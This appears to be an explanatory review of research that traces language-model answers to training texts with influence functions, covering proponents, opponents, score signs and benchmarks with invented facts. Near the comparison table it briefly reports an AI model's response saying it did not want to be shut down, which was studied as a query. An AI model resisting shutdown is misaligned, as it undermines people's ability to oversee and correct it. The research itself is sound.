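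The passage about Alemayehu Mariam gives no information about Alemayehu Shumye, but Alemayehu is an Ethiopian name, and Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia, is a good guess for where an Ethiopian died. The second-ranked passage for this query is a one-line comment thanking somebody for a song, under a title that contains both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu". Chang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on such associations between names and nationalities when it has learned little about the person. They found that partial matches were more frequent for rare facts, which supports this explanation.

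The same thing happened with other names. For "Lars Johansson speaks the following language", the top passage was about a Lars Johan Larsson born in 1849. For the birthplace of Jean-Baptiste Forest, which is Paris, the top passage was about another Jean-Baptiste, who had turned a Stanley Kubrick film into animated pictures. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model has learned a fact about the person. The model could answer "Paris" for Jacques-Louis David just because his name is French.

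The Gerlaw passage shows that a place can share its name with the person it was named after. This pattern gives the right answer to the Disneyland query, although the passage and the query have different subjects and answers. Park and colleagues had suspected that models learn from such patterns.

Some passages probably rank highly because they repeat the answer. Gradients add up over a passage, so a notice that repeats the word "English" dozens of times can build up a large similarity to a query whose answer is "English". The notice may also really support that answer, since training on it could make "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages.

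The podcast announcement retrieved for Cadillac looks like noise. Chang and colleagues found entirely irrelevant passages in relatively few cases, and these passages were often long or repetitive. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether such a passage is a ranking error or has an influence that nobody understands. Training the model for one step on the podcast announcement would show whether it makes "Detroit" more likely.

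Chang and colleagues also printed the top passage for ten queries chosen at random. Only the passage about Fran Drescher clearly states the fact. Most of the others share a name or a topic with the query, such as a recipe site's mention of *The Rachael Ray Show* for a query about Rachael Ray's citizenship. Ten examples are too few to estimate how often the top passage states the fact, but they give a fair idea of what a user would see.

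### Why very common facts retrieve fewer texts that state them

For facts with at least 10,000 matching passages, the share of proponents that entailed the fact fell, and so did the share that matched the subject or the answer, even though C4 contains more entailing examples of these facts to choose from.

Chang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to faulty queries. Their facts come from an automatically built dataset, and some of the subjects are ordinary nouns. One query is "City is located in the following country", with Finland as the dataset's answer. The word "city" appears on a huge number of web pages, so the query counts as a very common fact, although it is unclear how a model should interpret it. Such queries are concentrated among the most frequent facts because the count includes any passage that contains both names.

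Saturation may be another reason. For "Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in the following country", the model correctly answers "Germany", but the top passage is a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The model probably learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, so the query's remaining gradient may relate more to orchestras than to Munich.

If saturation had a strong effect in general, TrackStar should do worse on facts that the model already knows. Chang and colleagues compared facts the model knew with facts it didn't, using the collection of Wikipedia sentences. TrackStar found a sentence stating the fact in the top ten for 49% of the facts the model answered correctly and 52% of those it got wrong. The difference is in the expected direction but very small. Saturation may still matter more for the most common facts, which a model learns earliest.

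In the same comparison, one training step on a labelled sentence, which states the fact, raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.32 percentage points if the model already answered correctly, and by 1.10 points if it did not. For the sentences chosen by TrackStar, the gains were 0.69 and 1.42 points. The labelled sentences therefore had less than half the effect of TrackStar's choices on facts the model knew, but more than three quarters of it on facts the model got wrong. So part of the mismatch between the sentences that state a fact and those that most raise the probability of the answer arises because the tests use a finished model that has already learned most of the facts.

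### Where wrong answers come from

All the rankings so far were for the correct answer, apart from the one for "Présent". To find out where mistakes come from, Chang and colleagues retrieved proponents for the largest model's own answers to the 1,592 queries it got wrong. If the model had learned a false claim from a web page, that page should appear near the top of the ranking.

For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the top ten passages supported what the model had said. Many of the answers turned out to be correct. For example, the model answered that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, but the dataset lists him as a comedian, and he is both. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, and the top passage describes the Victoria Park in London. For the query about "City", it answered "United States", and the top passage was about the postal codes of Many, a town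 in Louisiana.

Chang and colleagues prepared a cleaner list of mistakes for other researchers by removing clearly ambiguous queries and answers that did not fit the question. This left 966 mistakes, so about 40% of the supposed mistakes were not clear factual errors. The 28.5% figure is therefore an overestimate of how often the model repeated a falsehood from its training data.

Only 7.1% of the proponents of the wrong answers stated or implied those answers. A much larger share were partial matches, and Chang and colleagues conclude that when the model is wrong, it is often guessing from incomplete information. This is plausible, because the associations between names and places that produce a correct guess for Alemayehu Shumye will produce wrong guesses for other people.

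However, TrackStar often misses supporting passages for correct answers too, so some of the wrong answers could come from false statements in C4 that it did not retrieve. A keyword search of C4 for the wrong answers would be a simple check. If most of the wrong answers are guesses, deleting false statements from the training data would correct only a few of them.

### Factual questions and reasoning questions

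Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied whether models draw on the same kinds of text to answer reasoning questions as they do to answer factual ones. They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that were pretrained on the same data. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as "What is the tallest mountain in the world and how tall is it?", and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required doing two-step arithmetic, solving a simple equation, or finding the slope of a line through two points.

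The researchers used EK-FAC influence functions to rank 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, drawn evenly from all of pretraining. The query was the model's complete response, including any reasoning steps. To test whether influence scores reflect causes, they had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading comprehension examples, then repeated this without the 2,000 highest-scoring examples. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 random examples and 43% after removing those chosen by TracIn. This supports the method for fine-tuning data but does not test whether it finds the pretraining texts from which a model learned a fact.

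Ruis and colleagues then searched the top 500 documents for each question for its answer, using keywords and another language model, and checked the hits by hand. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model's top documents and 30% in the larger model's. For the reasoning questions, they found 7.4% and none, even when they counted answers whose steps were spread over several documents.

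For the question about the tallest mountain, documents containing the answer ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. The first was a list of trivia questions that included almost the same question. Some answers appeared in other languages, as in a Portuguese news story about a young American who had climbed Everest. For a question about the larva of a housefly, the sixth document was a pest control company's page that mentions maggots.

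The 55% is not comparable with the results from C4. Ruis and colleagues looked at 500 documents per question instead of ten, but they searched only a small sample of the training data, which may not contain the answer. They also chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong. This may have lowered the success rate, because a document that contains the right answer does not necessarily support a model's wrong answer.

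They also measured how far different questions depended on the same documents. Each of the 5 million documents has a score for every question, so two questions can be compared by the correlation between their scores. Between two factual questions, the average correlation was 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger one. Between two slope questions, it was 0.32 for the smaller model and even higher for the larger one. One page about the order of arithmetic operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. The trivia list was in the top ten for 4 of the 40 factual questions, including one about the largest ocean, which the list also answers.

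Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents that carry out similar calculations. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents often included code or formulas for calculating a slope. Similar wording explains only part of the correlation between questions. When the smaller model had to repeat a slope that the question gave, the correlation with the real slope questions was about 0.05. The evidence was weaker for equations, where the researchers think superficial similarities explain most of the correlation.

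Form can matter for facts too. The highest correlation between two factual questions was 0.63, between one about the chemical symbol for gold and the one about housefly larvae. All they have in common is that both are short "what" questions and that the smaller model put the key word of each answer in quotation marks.

The low correlations show that factual answers depend on documents specific to each question. This is consistent with a model learning a fact from texts about that fact, but doesn't prove it, because documents about other people with the same first name as the person in the question would also be specific to that question.

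### Word order and memorised passages

A text that clearly states a fact may have no effect if it puts the parts of the fact in the wrong order. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found this in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which introduced the EK-FAC method for language models. They studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and searched at least 10 million pretraining passages for most of their queries.

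For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the first president before Washington's name. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers wrote sentences about an invented country and computed how much each would influence the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff".

Sentences that named the office before Pfaff had consistently high influence, even with different wording. Sentences that named Pfaff first, such as "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", had much lower influence. Deleting the reference to the presidency from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so its small influence came from the name alone, and the sentence had not strengthened the link between the office and the name. A second invented fact, about the composition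 of a substance called gleem, gave the same result.

The order also mattered for translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one passage in which each English sentence was followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116. When each pair was reversed, the influence was 0.030, little more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model uses its lower layers to interpret the words it has already read and its upper layers to choose the next word. A sentence beginning with "Zorald Pfaff" trains the model to recognise the name and predict what follows, whereas the query requires it to produce the name. These tasks would then use different parameters, so learning one would not directly improve the other.

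Some entailing examples should therefore not rank highly. "Paris was the birthplace of Jacques-Louis David" states his birthplace, but may do little to make "Paris" more likely at the end of "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of". MRR would still count this sentence as a correct result. Grosse and colleagues caution that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, and that over a full training run a model might learn to connect the two orders in ways the scores don't capture.

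The researchers also looked for memorisation. For six queries containing famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*, all of the top 100 passages included nearly identical text, which shows that the method can detect copying when it occurs. In an AI assistant's ordinary responses, they found no clear case of a whole sentence copied from the training data, even among passages preselected for sharing words with the response.

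No single passage dominated the ordinary responses either. The scores estimate how much one extra copy of a passage would raise the logarithm of the response's probability, so a score of 1 means the extra copy would multiply the probability by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. They conclude that the model learned these responses from many texts together.

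However, a low score does not rule out memorisation. The top passage for the *Anna Karenina* quotation had an influence of only 0.009, so an extra copy would raise the quotation's probability by less than 1%. The effect is probably this small because the model has already learned the quotation from many web pages. For memorised text, the ranking is therefore more informative than the size of the scores.

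### Searching for exact matches

OLMoTrace also finds memorised passages, but without calculating influence. It keeps the phrases in a response that match the training data and contain the rarest words, about one phrase for every 20 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them with BM25, using the prompt and response as the query. A language model that mostly agreed with a human expert gave the top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

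Liu and colleagues describe shared wording as a rule of thumb for finding texts that are likely to be influential, though they make no claim about causes. Grosse and colleagues' results support this rule for famous quotations, because the passages with the same words were also the most influential.

The rule is much less reliable for calculations. Ruis and colleagues found 43 documents that contained the answer to a step in one of the smaller model's reasoning questions, but only 9 of them ranked among the top 1,000. Two documents that together gave a complete answer ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model solves a mathematics competition problem, and the system finds one of its steps, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the fine-tuning data. That match doesn't show by itself that the model copied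 the step.

For ordinary facts, exact matching would also miss most of the indirect proponents that TrackStar finds, such as the biography of Alemayehu Mariam, which shares only a first name with the query about Alemayehu Shumye. But a match from OLMoTrace is easy to verify and certain to be in the training data, whereas an influence score is an estimate that may be wrong.

### Do larger models learn more from texts that state the fact?

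Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top results stated the fact more often for larger models and later in training. They suggest that more capable models rely more on texts that state the facts. The other two studies seem to disagree. Ruis and colleagues found answers less often for their larger model, and Grosse and colleagues found that larger models depended on texts more abstractly related to the query.

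| | Chang and colleagues | Ruis and colleagues | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes (parameters) | 154 million to 8 billion | 7 billion and 35 billion | 810 million to 52 billion |
| Texts searched in the size comparison | 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | 5 million pretraining documents | At least 10 million pretraining passages for most queries |
| Queries | The same 5,415 facts for every model | 40 factual questions per model, 16 of them shared | Conversations, mathematics, code and some facts |
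| Measure | Rank of the first sentence stating the fact | Answer in the top 500 | Researchers' reading of the top passages |
| Result for larger models | More texts that state the fact | Fewer texts with the answer | More abstract connections, but not for simple facts |

The disagreement with Grosse and colleagues is mostly due to differences in the queries. Their clearest examples of abstraction are long responses that do not state a simple fact, so there is no answer for a training passage to contain. For a response in which an assistant said that it did not want to be shut down, the top passages for the smallest model merely shared phrases such as "continue existing", while those for the largest model included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer faces separation from its crew.

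For simple factual queries, Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 passages often contained the necessary information at every model size. For example, for the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the passages they show for the smallest and largest models both name the index. Like Chang and colleagues' results, these results show that large models' proponents can state the fact. But Grosse and colleagues give no counts, so we can't tell whether large models' proponents state it more often than small models' do.

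Ruis and colleagues' result concerns facts, so the conflict is more direct, but their two models mostly answered different questions. The researchers think the answers appeared less often for the larger model because its questions were more obscure. One of its questions was when the Beinecke Library opened, and a small sample of the training data may not contain any document with that date.

Another of their searches supports this explanation. They found 73 documents with answers to the smaller model's factual questions, and 35 ranked in the top 1,000. For the larger model, they found only 17 such documents, but 15 ranked in the top 1,000. So the larger model seemed more likely to depend on a document with the answer when one was available. These proportions are probably too high, because the counts seem to include documents that the researchers first found by searching the top of the rankings.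 But the results don't support the idea that larger models rely less on texts that state the fact.

Ruis and colleagues also found that the most influential documents for factual questions had stronger effects on the larger model, even when they compared only questions given to both models. This is compatible with the trend Chang and colleagues observed, although a document can have a strong effect without stating the fact.

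Differences in method could also affect the results. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues computed influence only for the parameters that process each token separately, and left out the attention parameters, which control how information passes between tokens. TrackStar uses both kinds. The choice of parameters can change whether the top passage states the fact. When Grosse and colleagues used only the middle layers of their largest model for the inflation query, the top passage discussed several economic indicators but not the Consumer Price Index. When they used only the lower or only the upper layers, the top passage named the index.

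Chang and colleagues' comparison is the best controlled of the three, because every model trained on the same data in the same order and had the same queries and the same collection to search. Compression probably worsened the results most for the largest model, so the real trend may be stronger. The trend also doesn't seem to arise merely because larger models know more of the facts, since TrackStar did about as well on the facts the largest model got right as on those it got wrong.

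But the trend comes from the search through Wikipedia sentences, so it does not show which texts taught the models the facts. Also, the largest model tested has 8 billion parameters, close to the size of the smaller model that Ruis and colleagues used. To find out whether the trend continues in larger models, researchers would have to give them the same factual questions and search all of their training data.

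The proponents of a fact may also differ greatly between models. For the 36 questions that Ruis and colleagues gave to both models, the average correlation between the two models' document scores was only 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for the capital of Belgium, although both models gave the same response. Some of this disagreement may be noise in the estimates. Comparing two training runs of the same model could measure that noise.

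## Opponents: what a negative score shows

The evidence so far about factual answers comes from the top of the ranking. Opponents are at the bottom, and training on one makes the query's answer less likely. The score measures only this effect on the answer's probability, and a text can lower that probability without contradicting the answer.

### Opposing an answer without contradicting it

In the earlier example, a model gives Paris, Lyon and Rome probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as completions of "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of". A training text with the same features as the query and "Lyon" as its next word scores −0.44. The true sentence "André-Marie Ampère was born in the city of Lyon" scores −0.22 if its features overlap half as much with the query's and the model gives the same three probabilities for its last word. This sentence is about a physicist and doesn't contradict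 any fact about David. It is an opponent because training on it raises the probability of "Lyon" after similar words, which leaves less probability for "Paris".

Conversely, a text can deny the fact and still be a proponent. In the sentence "It is a myth that Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of Paris", the model still has to predict "Paris" at the end. With the same probabilities and a feature dot product of 0.8, the sentence scores 0.8 × 0.26, or about +0.21. A false statement that puts the city before the person, such as "Lyon was the birthplace of Jacques-Louis David", may have almost no effect on the query, since Grosse and colleagues found that reversed statements of a fact had little influence.

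The gradients of a web page's sentences add up, so a page can state the fact and still be an opponent of the answer. Suppose a page gives the birthplaces of David and three people born in Lyon. The sentence about David scores +0.26 and the other three score −0.22 each, for a total of −0.40.

A negative score doesn't show that a text is false. If the model wrongly answers "Lyon" and a researcher traces that answer, sentences that correctly say David was born in Paris are likely to be opponents.

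The sign of a score depends on the convention. Adding a proponent to the training data lowers the loss on the query, and removing it raises the loss, so the same text can get a score of either sign depending on which change the score measures. Sindlinger and colleagues note that their formula has the opposite sign to Koh and Liang's original one for this reason. In *Small edits, large models* (2026), which traces a model's answers about animal welfare to edited Wikipedia articles, the most influential document has the most negative score, so a reader who took the lowest-scoring documents for opponents would get the result backwards.

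### When the model is almost certain

Suppose the model now gives Paris a probability of 0.98, and Lyon and Rome 0.01 each. The query's error is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01). The table compares two training texts with the same features as the query. The last column shows the effect of one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

| City in the training text | Error | Score | Cosine with the query | New probability of Paris |
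|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | +0.0006 | +1 | 98.006% |
| Lyon | (0.98, −0.99, 0.01) | −0.0294 | −0.86 | 97.7% |

The score of the Lyon text is 49 times as large as that of the Paris text. When the wrong answers are equally likely, as here, this ratio is the probability of the right answer divided by the combined probability of the wrong ones. It would be 1.5 if Paris had a probability of 0.6, and 999 if the probability were 0.999. So the higher the probability a model gives the right answer, the larger the scores of the strongest opponents are compared with those of the texts that confirm it.

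This doesn't mean the training data contain much evidence against Paris. Suppose 98% of the training texts with these features end in "Paris" and 1% end in each of the other cities, which matches the model's probabilities. The many weak proponents then balance the few strong opponents, and the average score is exactly zero (0.98 × 0.0006 − 0.02 × 0.0294 = 0).

Once training has brought the average loss to its lowest point, the gradients of the training examples average zero, and so do their dot products with the gradient of any query. Every query that has proponents must therefore also have opponents, whatever the texts contain. Training of large language models usually stops before this point, so for them these averages are only approximately zero.

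A large majority of positive or negative scores is therefore hard to interpret. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which fine-tunes language models as tutors for languages with little digital text, reports that most of its training examples had a positive average score on the validation data. The data could have been good, but a few strong opponents could also have offset many weak proponents. Averaging over queries also hides examples that helped with some queries and hurt others.

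Unit normalisation removes the 49-fold gap. The cosines are +1 for the Paris text and −0.86 for the Lyon text, so the Paris score is now larger in magnitude. Scaling only the training text's gradient gives the same ratio, because the query's gradient has the same length in both comparisons. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of scaling in its rankings. The scaled scores don't show that a training step on the Lyon text would change the answer's probability far more than a step on the Paris text.

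With the log-odds used in *TRAK*, the Lyon text's score is still 49 times the size of the Paris text's. The log-odds keep the query's gradient from fading, which multiplies both scores by 50, to +0.03 for the Paris text and −1.47 for the Lyon text, before the correction K. TRAK uses the log-odds for the training texts too, which would enlarge the Paris text's gradient 50 times and leave the Lyon text's almost unchanged. But the factor 1 − p in its formula, which is 0.02 for the Paris text and 0.99 for the Lyon text, exactly cancels this enlargement, so neither score changes further.

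### Retrieved opponents in language tasks

In *TRAK*, Park and colleagues printed some opponents for BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify whether a sentence answers a question. The table paraphrases the two queries they chose at random and the training examples with the highest and lowest scores.

| Query | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| What genre is the band Lindisfarne? They are a folk-rock group. (Yes) | What genre does the nightclub Junk feature? It hosts top dance music acts. (Yes) | Which genre did Madonna start out in? She began her career as a disco diva. (No) |
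| What can the enzyme rubisco do by mistake? It can waste up to half the carbon fixed by the Calvin cycle. (No) | What can clothing provide during hazardous activities? It can provide a hygienic barrier. (No) | What special skill do quantum dot LEDs have? They can create almost any colour. (Yes) |

Both opponents resemble their queries in form but not in subject, and they have the opposite label. Pruthi and colleagues similarly found lookalike digits among the opponents of handwritten digits. The example about Madonna also seems to be mislabeled, since the sentence does answer the question. The wrong label may have made it a stronger opponent, as with the misclassified examples that Pruthi and colleagues had to leave out of their lists.

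A training example can have a negative score even when the model represents it as similar to the query. Park and colleagues also traced a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions. For one image and its caption, the training example that the model placed closest to them, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative score. This is plausible because CLIP must match each image with its own caption rather than the captions of similar images.

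These were illustrations, and Park and colleagues did not remove the opponents to see whether the predictions improved. Opponents are also easy to understand in a classifier with two labels, because every example with the other label favours the only alternative. A language model instead chooses among many thousands of tokens at each of the hundreds of positions in a passage.

### Related texts at both ends of the ranking

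Ruis and colleagues, who traced factual and reasoning answers to 5 million pretraining documents, also examined the documents at the bottom of their rankings. They counted how many came from each source, such as Wikipedia or code, and compared the counts with a random sample of the pretraining data.

For the reasoning questions, StackExchange pages were 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 documents as in a random sample, and 62 times as common in the larger model's. StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions. Other code was about twice as common as expected further down the top part of the ranking. The bottom of the ranking had almost the same pattern. Of the 500 documents that appeared most often among the 5,000 lowest-ranked for the smaller model's reasoning questions, the vast majority were code, compared with only a small share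 of documents in random samples.

The factual questions gave a similar result with different sources. Wikipedia and a collection of mathematics and trivia were over-represented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

The formula for the score suggests why. In the three-city example, the score is the overlap in features multiplied by the overlap in errors. An unrelated text has almost no overlap in features, so its score is close to zero whatever its next word is. A related text has a larger overlap, and its next word determines whether the score is positive or negative. The middle of the ranking should therefore contain mostly unrelated texts, and both ends related ones.

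Code was over-represented among both the proponents and the opponents, which suggests that it strongly affects these answers in both directions. Its excess among the opponents therefore does not show that code is bad for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues leave open which kinds of code help and which hurt. The effect may not be specific to reasoning, because code was also over-represented in both groups for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, such as one that gave the slope of a line and then asked for it.

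Ruis and colleagues suggest that some opponents may have a negative influence on a type of response in general, whatever its content. Two of the larger model's control questions, one about the slope of a line and the other about bananas on a tree, had document scores with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was about 0.2 among the positive scores and 0.44 among the negative ones.

A document near the bottom of the ranking can even contain part of a correct answer, like the one mentioned earlier that placed 4,997,351st out of 5 million.

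### The missing test on facts

Ruis and colleagues did not report whether the lowest-ranked documents for factual questions contradicted the models' answers. The models answered half of the questions wrongly, so some of these documents might have contained the right answers.

No study seems to have retrieved the opponents of a language model's factual answers and checked their effect. The fact-tracing experiments of Akyürek and colleagues and of Chang and colleagues evaluated only proponents. MRR and recall@10 depend only on how highly the correct texts rank, and Chang and colleagues ran the tail-patch test on the top ten passages. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more they supported the right answer than a wrong one, but they too were looking for sentences that had taught the model the fact.

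TrackStar already calculates a cosine for every passage, so returning the ten lowest would take hardly any extra computation. A tail-patch test could then show whether one training step on each of them lowers the answer's probability.

Retraining would be a stronger test, and Dai and colleagues have shown how it could work for grammar. They trained small models on Wikipedia and ranked the training sentences by how much they supported a preference for grammatical sentences over nearly identical ungrammatical ones. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain the phenomenon and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The equivalent test for opponents would remove the lowest-ranked sentences and check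 whether accuracy rises.

Such a test should use facts the model is unsure of, because an answer with a probability of 98% can gain at most two percentage points. It should also leave out passages with scores near zero, because the sign of those scores may be wrong. TrackStar's random projection alone causes a typical error of about 0.004 in the cosine, so a passage with a cosine of −0.002 could easily be a weak proponent.

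### Anti-documents

A collection of texts that contradict known facts would make this test easier. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built something close to it in *DataDignity*. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist, with five short questions each. For each article, they also wrote an "anti-document" that keeps the topic, the name, the style and much of the wording but deletes or changes the facts needed to answer the questions.

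The researchers then continued pretraining nine language models on this collection, apparently with the anti-documents included. They asked each model the questions and tested whether various methods could find the article behind its response, or a paraphrase of it. The anti-documents counted as wrong results.

An anti-document is therefore a text that does not support the answer, and it may or may not be an opponent. An anti-document that changes David's birthplace to Lyon would probably be an opponent of "Paris". One that only deletes his birthplace could have a score of either sign, and it might be a proponent because it repeats his name and describes a French painter. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier did not calculate influence scores, so the effect of the anti-documents on the models is unknown.

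On average, the best of eleven text-matching methods for each model and type of question found a correct source in the top ten for 37.3% of the responses. A scoring model trained to prefer true sources over anti-documents and other wrong texts found one for 52.2%, when tested on articles it had not seen in training. For plain questions, the text-matching methods found a correct source for 55.7% of the responses and the scoring model for 77.2%. For indirect questions, the rates were 12.0% and 17.7%.

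These results show that training on difficult wrong examples helps. But recall@10 doesn't measure whether a source ranks above its anti-document, so we can't tell from it how well any method separates the two. A better measure would be how often the source ranks higher.

The researchers' other method, SteerFuse, compares the direction of the model's internal representation of a document with the direction that would make the words of the answer more likely. In the exact formula, the second direction also points away from competing words, in proportion to their probabilities. SteerFuse leaves that part out to save computation, so it does not specifically penalise a document whose representation points towards a rival answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier acknowledge that this omission can matter when competing words have substantial probability.

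### Scores without a sign

Berdoz and colleagues drop the distinction between proponents and opponents in their method, bidirectional gradient optimisation. The method trains the model on the query and measures how this changes the model's prediction of each text, whereas the usual procedure estimates how training on a text would change the model's prediction of the query. To a first approximation, the two effects are equal, because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order.

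The method makes two copies of the finished model. One takes ten training steps that make the query more likely, and the other takes ten steps that make it less likely. The score of a training text is

score = | loss on the text in the first copy − loss on the text in the second copy |

The vertical bars make the score always positive. Without them, the difference would be negative for a proponent, since the first copy would predict it better, and positive for an opponent.

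In the three-city example, a simple version of this method would rank the Lyon text above the Paris text, because 0.44 is larger than 0.26. If the model were 98% sure of Paris, the Lyon text would score 49 times as high as the Paris text. Berdoz and colleagues call the top-ranked texts proponents, but these can include texts that made the answer less likely.

They defend discarding the sign because a text can influence a freely written sentence in either direction, and they want to measure how strongly the two are connected. This is reasonable for finding related training texts but less useful for finding where an answer came from. Keeping the sign would take no extra computation.

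In practice, many of the retrieved texts were probably true proponents. One training step on the top three texts changed the probability of a factual sentence by 101% on average. A probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so some of the changes must have been increases. In a separate test on literary texts, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top-ranked texts for four generated passages and retrained the model. This raised the loss on the passages more than removing the texts chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko did. Removing mostly opponents should have lowered the loss. But this small test of writing style does not show how many opponents were on the lists for factual sentences.

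Each altered copy can reveal both proponents and opponents, so the two directions in the method's name don't correspond to the two kinds of text. The researchers also tested each copy separately. With the top three texts, the copy that made the query less likely gave a change of 83.4%, and the copy that made it more likely gave only 22.5%. For very small steps, both copies should produce the same ranking, so the steps were probably large enough for the curvature of the loss to matter.

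### When the sign changes during training

A text can be a proponent at one point in training and an opponent at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues demonstrated this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) with a small network that learned the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones, separating animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

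Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but made its predictions for "sparrow" worse when it began to separate mammals from birds.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the network predicts only two features, "animal" and "bird", and so far represents the dog and the sparrow identically. The feature overlap is then 1, and the score is the dot product of the errors, which are the predictions minus the correct values.

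| Stage | Prediction for both (animal, bird) | Error for dog | Error for sparrow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned yet | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | +1 |
| Both recognised as animals | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | −0.25 |

At first, the dog and sparrow examples both raise the prediction for "animal". Once the network has learned to predict "animal", the only remaining errors are on "bird", and they have opposite signs for the two examples. This change comes from the state of the network, since the facts about dogs and sparrows stay the same.

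Lee and colleagues measured the influence by making small random changes to the network's parameters around each checkpoint. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together under these changes, learning one helps with the other. They also derived the influence mathematically for this network, and retrained the network without "dog", comparing its loss on "sparrow" with the original run's throughout training. All three methods showed that the influence changes sign.

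In another experiment, they removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times in a run of 10,000. For "cat", removing "dog" hurt most around pass 3,000 and helped most around pass 6,000. Both times matched the extremes of the measured influence. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier, as expected, because the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

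This is strong evidence that the sign can change, though it comes from a network with eight examples. The researchers found similar changes in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Very early in training, when the model was perhaps still learning where punctuation belongs, opening brackets helped it learn closing brackets, and vice versa. Soon afterwards, as the model learned to tell them apart, each began to make predictions of the other worse. However, the researchers only measured influence for the brackets and did not confirm the change of sign by retraining.

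They did not study facts, but the same could happen with facts. Early in training, the sentence about Ampère's birth in Lyon might help a model learn that the name of a French city is likely to follow a French name and "was born in the city of". That would make "Paris" more likely for David. Later, when the model has to choose between French cities, the same sentence would make "Lyon" more likely and "Paris" less likely.

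An "opponent" at the last checkpoint is a text that would make the answer less likely if training continued. The text may not have made the answer less likely over the whole training run, and it may even have helped the model learn it.

TracIn adds up the scores from several checkpoints, which estimates the total effect but can hide the difference between the two stages. In the simplified example, adding one checkpoint from each stage gives +0.75, which makes "dog" a proponent of "sparrow". Adding one checkpoint from the first stage and five from the second gives −0.25, which makes it an opponent. Reporting each checkpoint's score separately would show when the text helped and when it hurt.

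## Tests with invented facts: when the ranking fails and why

When a ranking leaves out the texts that state a fact, either the method has failed or the model did not learn the fact from those texts. Invented facts make it easier to tell which, because they appear only in documents the experimenter wrote.

Akyürek and colleagues used invented facts in 2022, but theirs differed from real facts in several ways at once, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), a family of datasets designed to vary one property at a time, such as how many documents state each fact or whether the data contain misleading lookalikes.

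### Made-up functions and sorting rules

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

In the first task, each fact is a function that returns the same value for every number. The function's name, such as f7, and its value, such as v7, are new tokens that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary, so no pretraining text could have contained them. Another language model wrote up to 50 documents about each function, in forms such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet or a set of software tests. For f7, the query is "The output of f7(67) is" and the answer is v7. None of the documents contains the words "the output of" or shows the function applied to a number from 1 to 100, so the model can't answer by repeating a memorised sentence.

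In the second task, a depot sends each item to the Cedar queue or the Birch queue according to one of its four properties. For example, luggage with a red strap goes to Birch, and all other luggage goes to Cedar, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document lists eight sorted items and then states the rule. The query describes an item with a new combination of properties and a noun that the documents never use, such as "valise".

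The models learned the functions with 89% accuracy from one document per function and 100% from five or more. The rules took more documents to learn. Accuracy was 69% with three documents per rule and 96% with 50, so some of the poor results on rules come from models that had only partly learned them.

The measure is recall@N. If N documents state the fact, recall@N is the share of them that rank in the top N. A perfect method scores 1, and a random order scores about 0.02.

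### More documents and lookalikes

The table shows the results with 50 facts. The last two columns are averages over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Method | Functions, 1 document each | Functions, 10 each | Functions, 50 each | Functions with lookalikes | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
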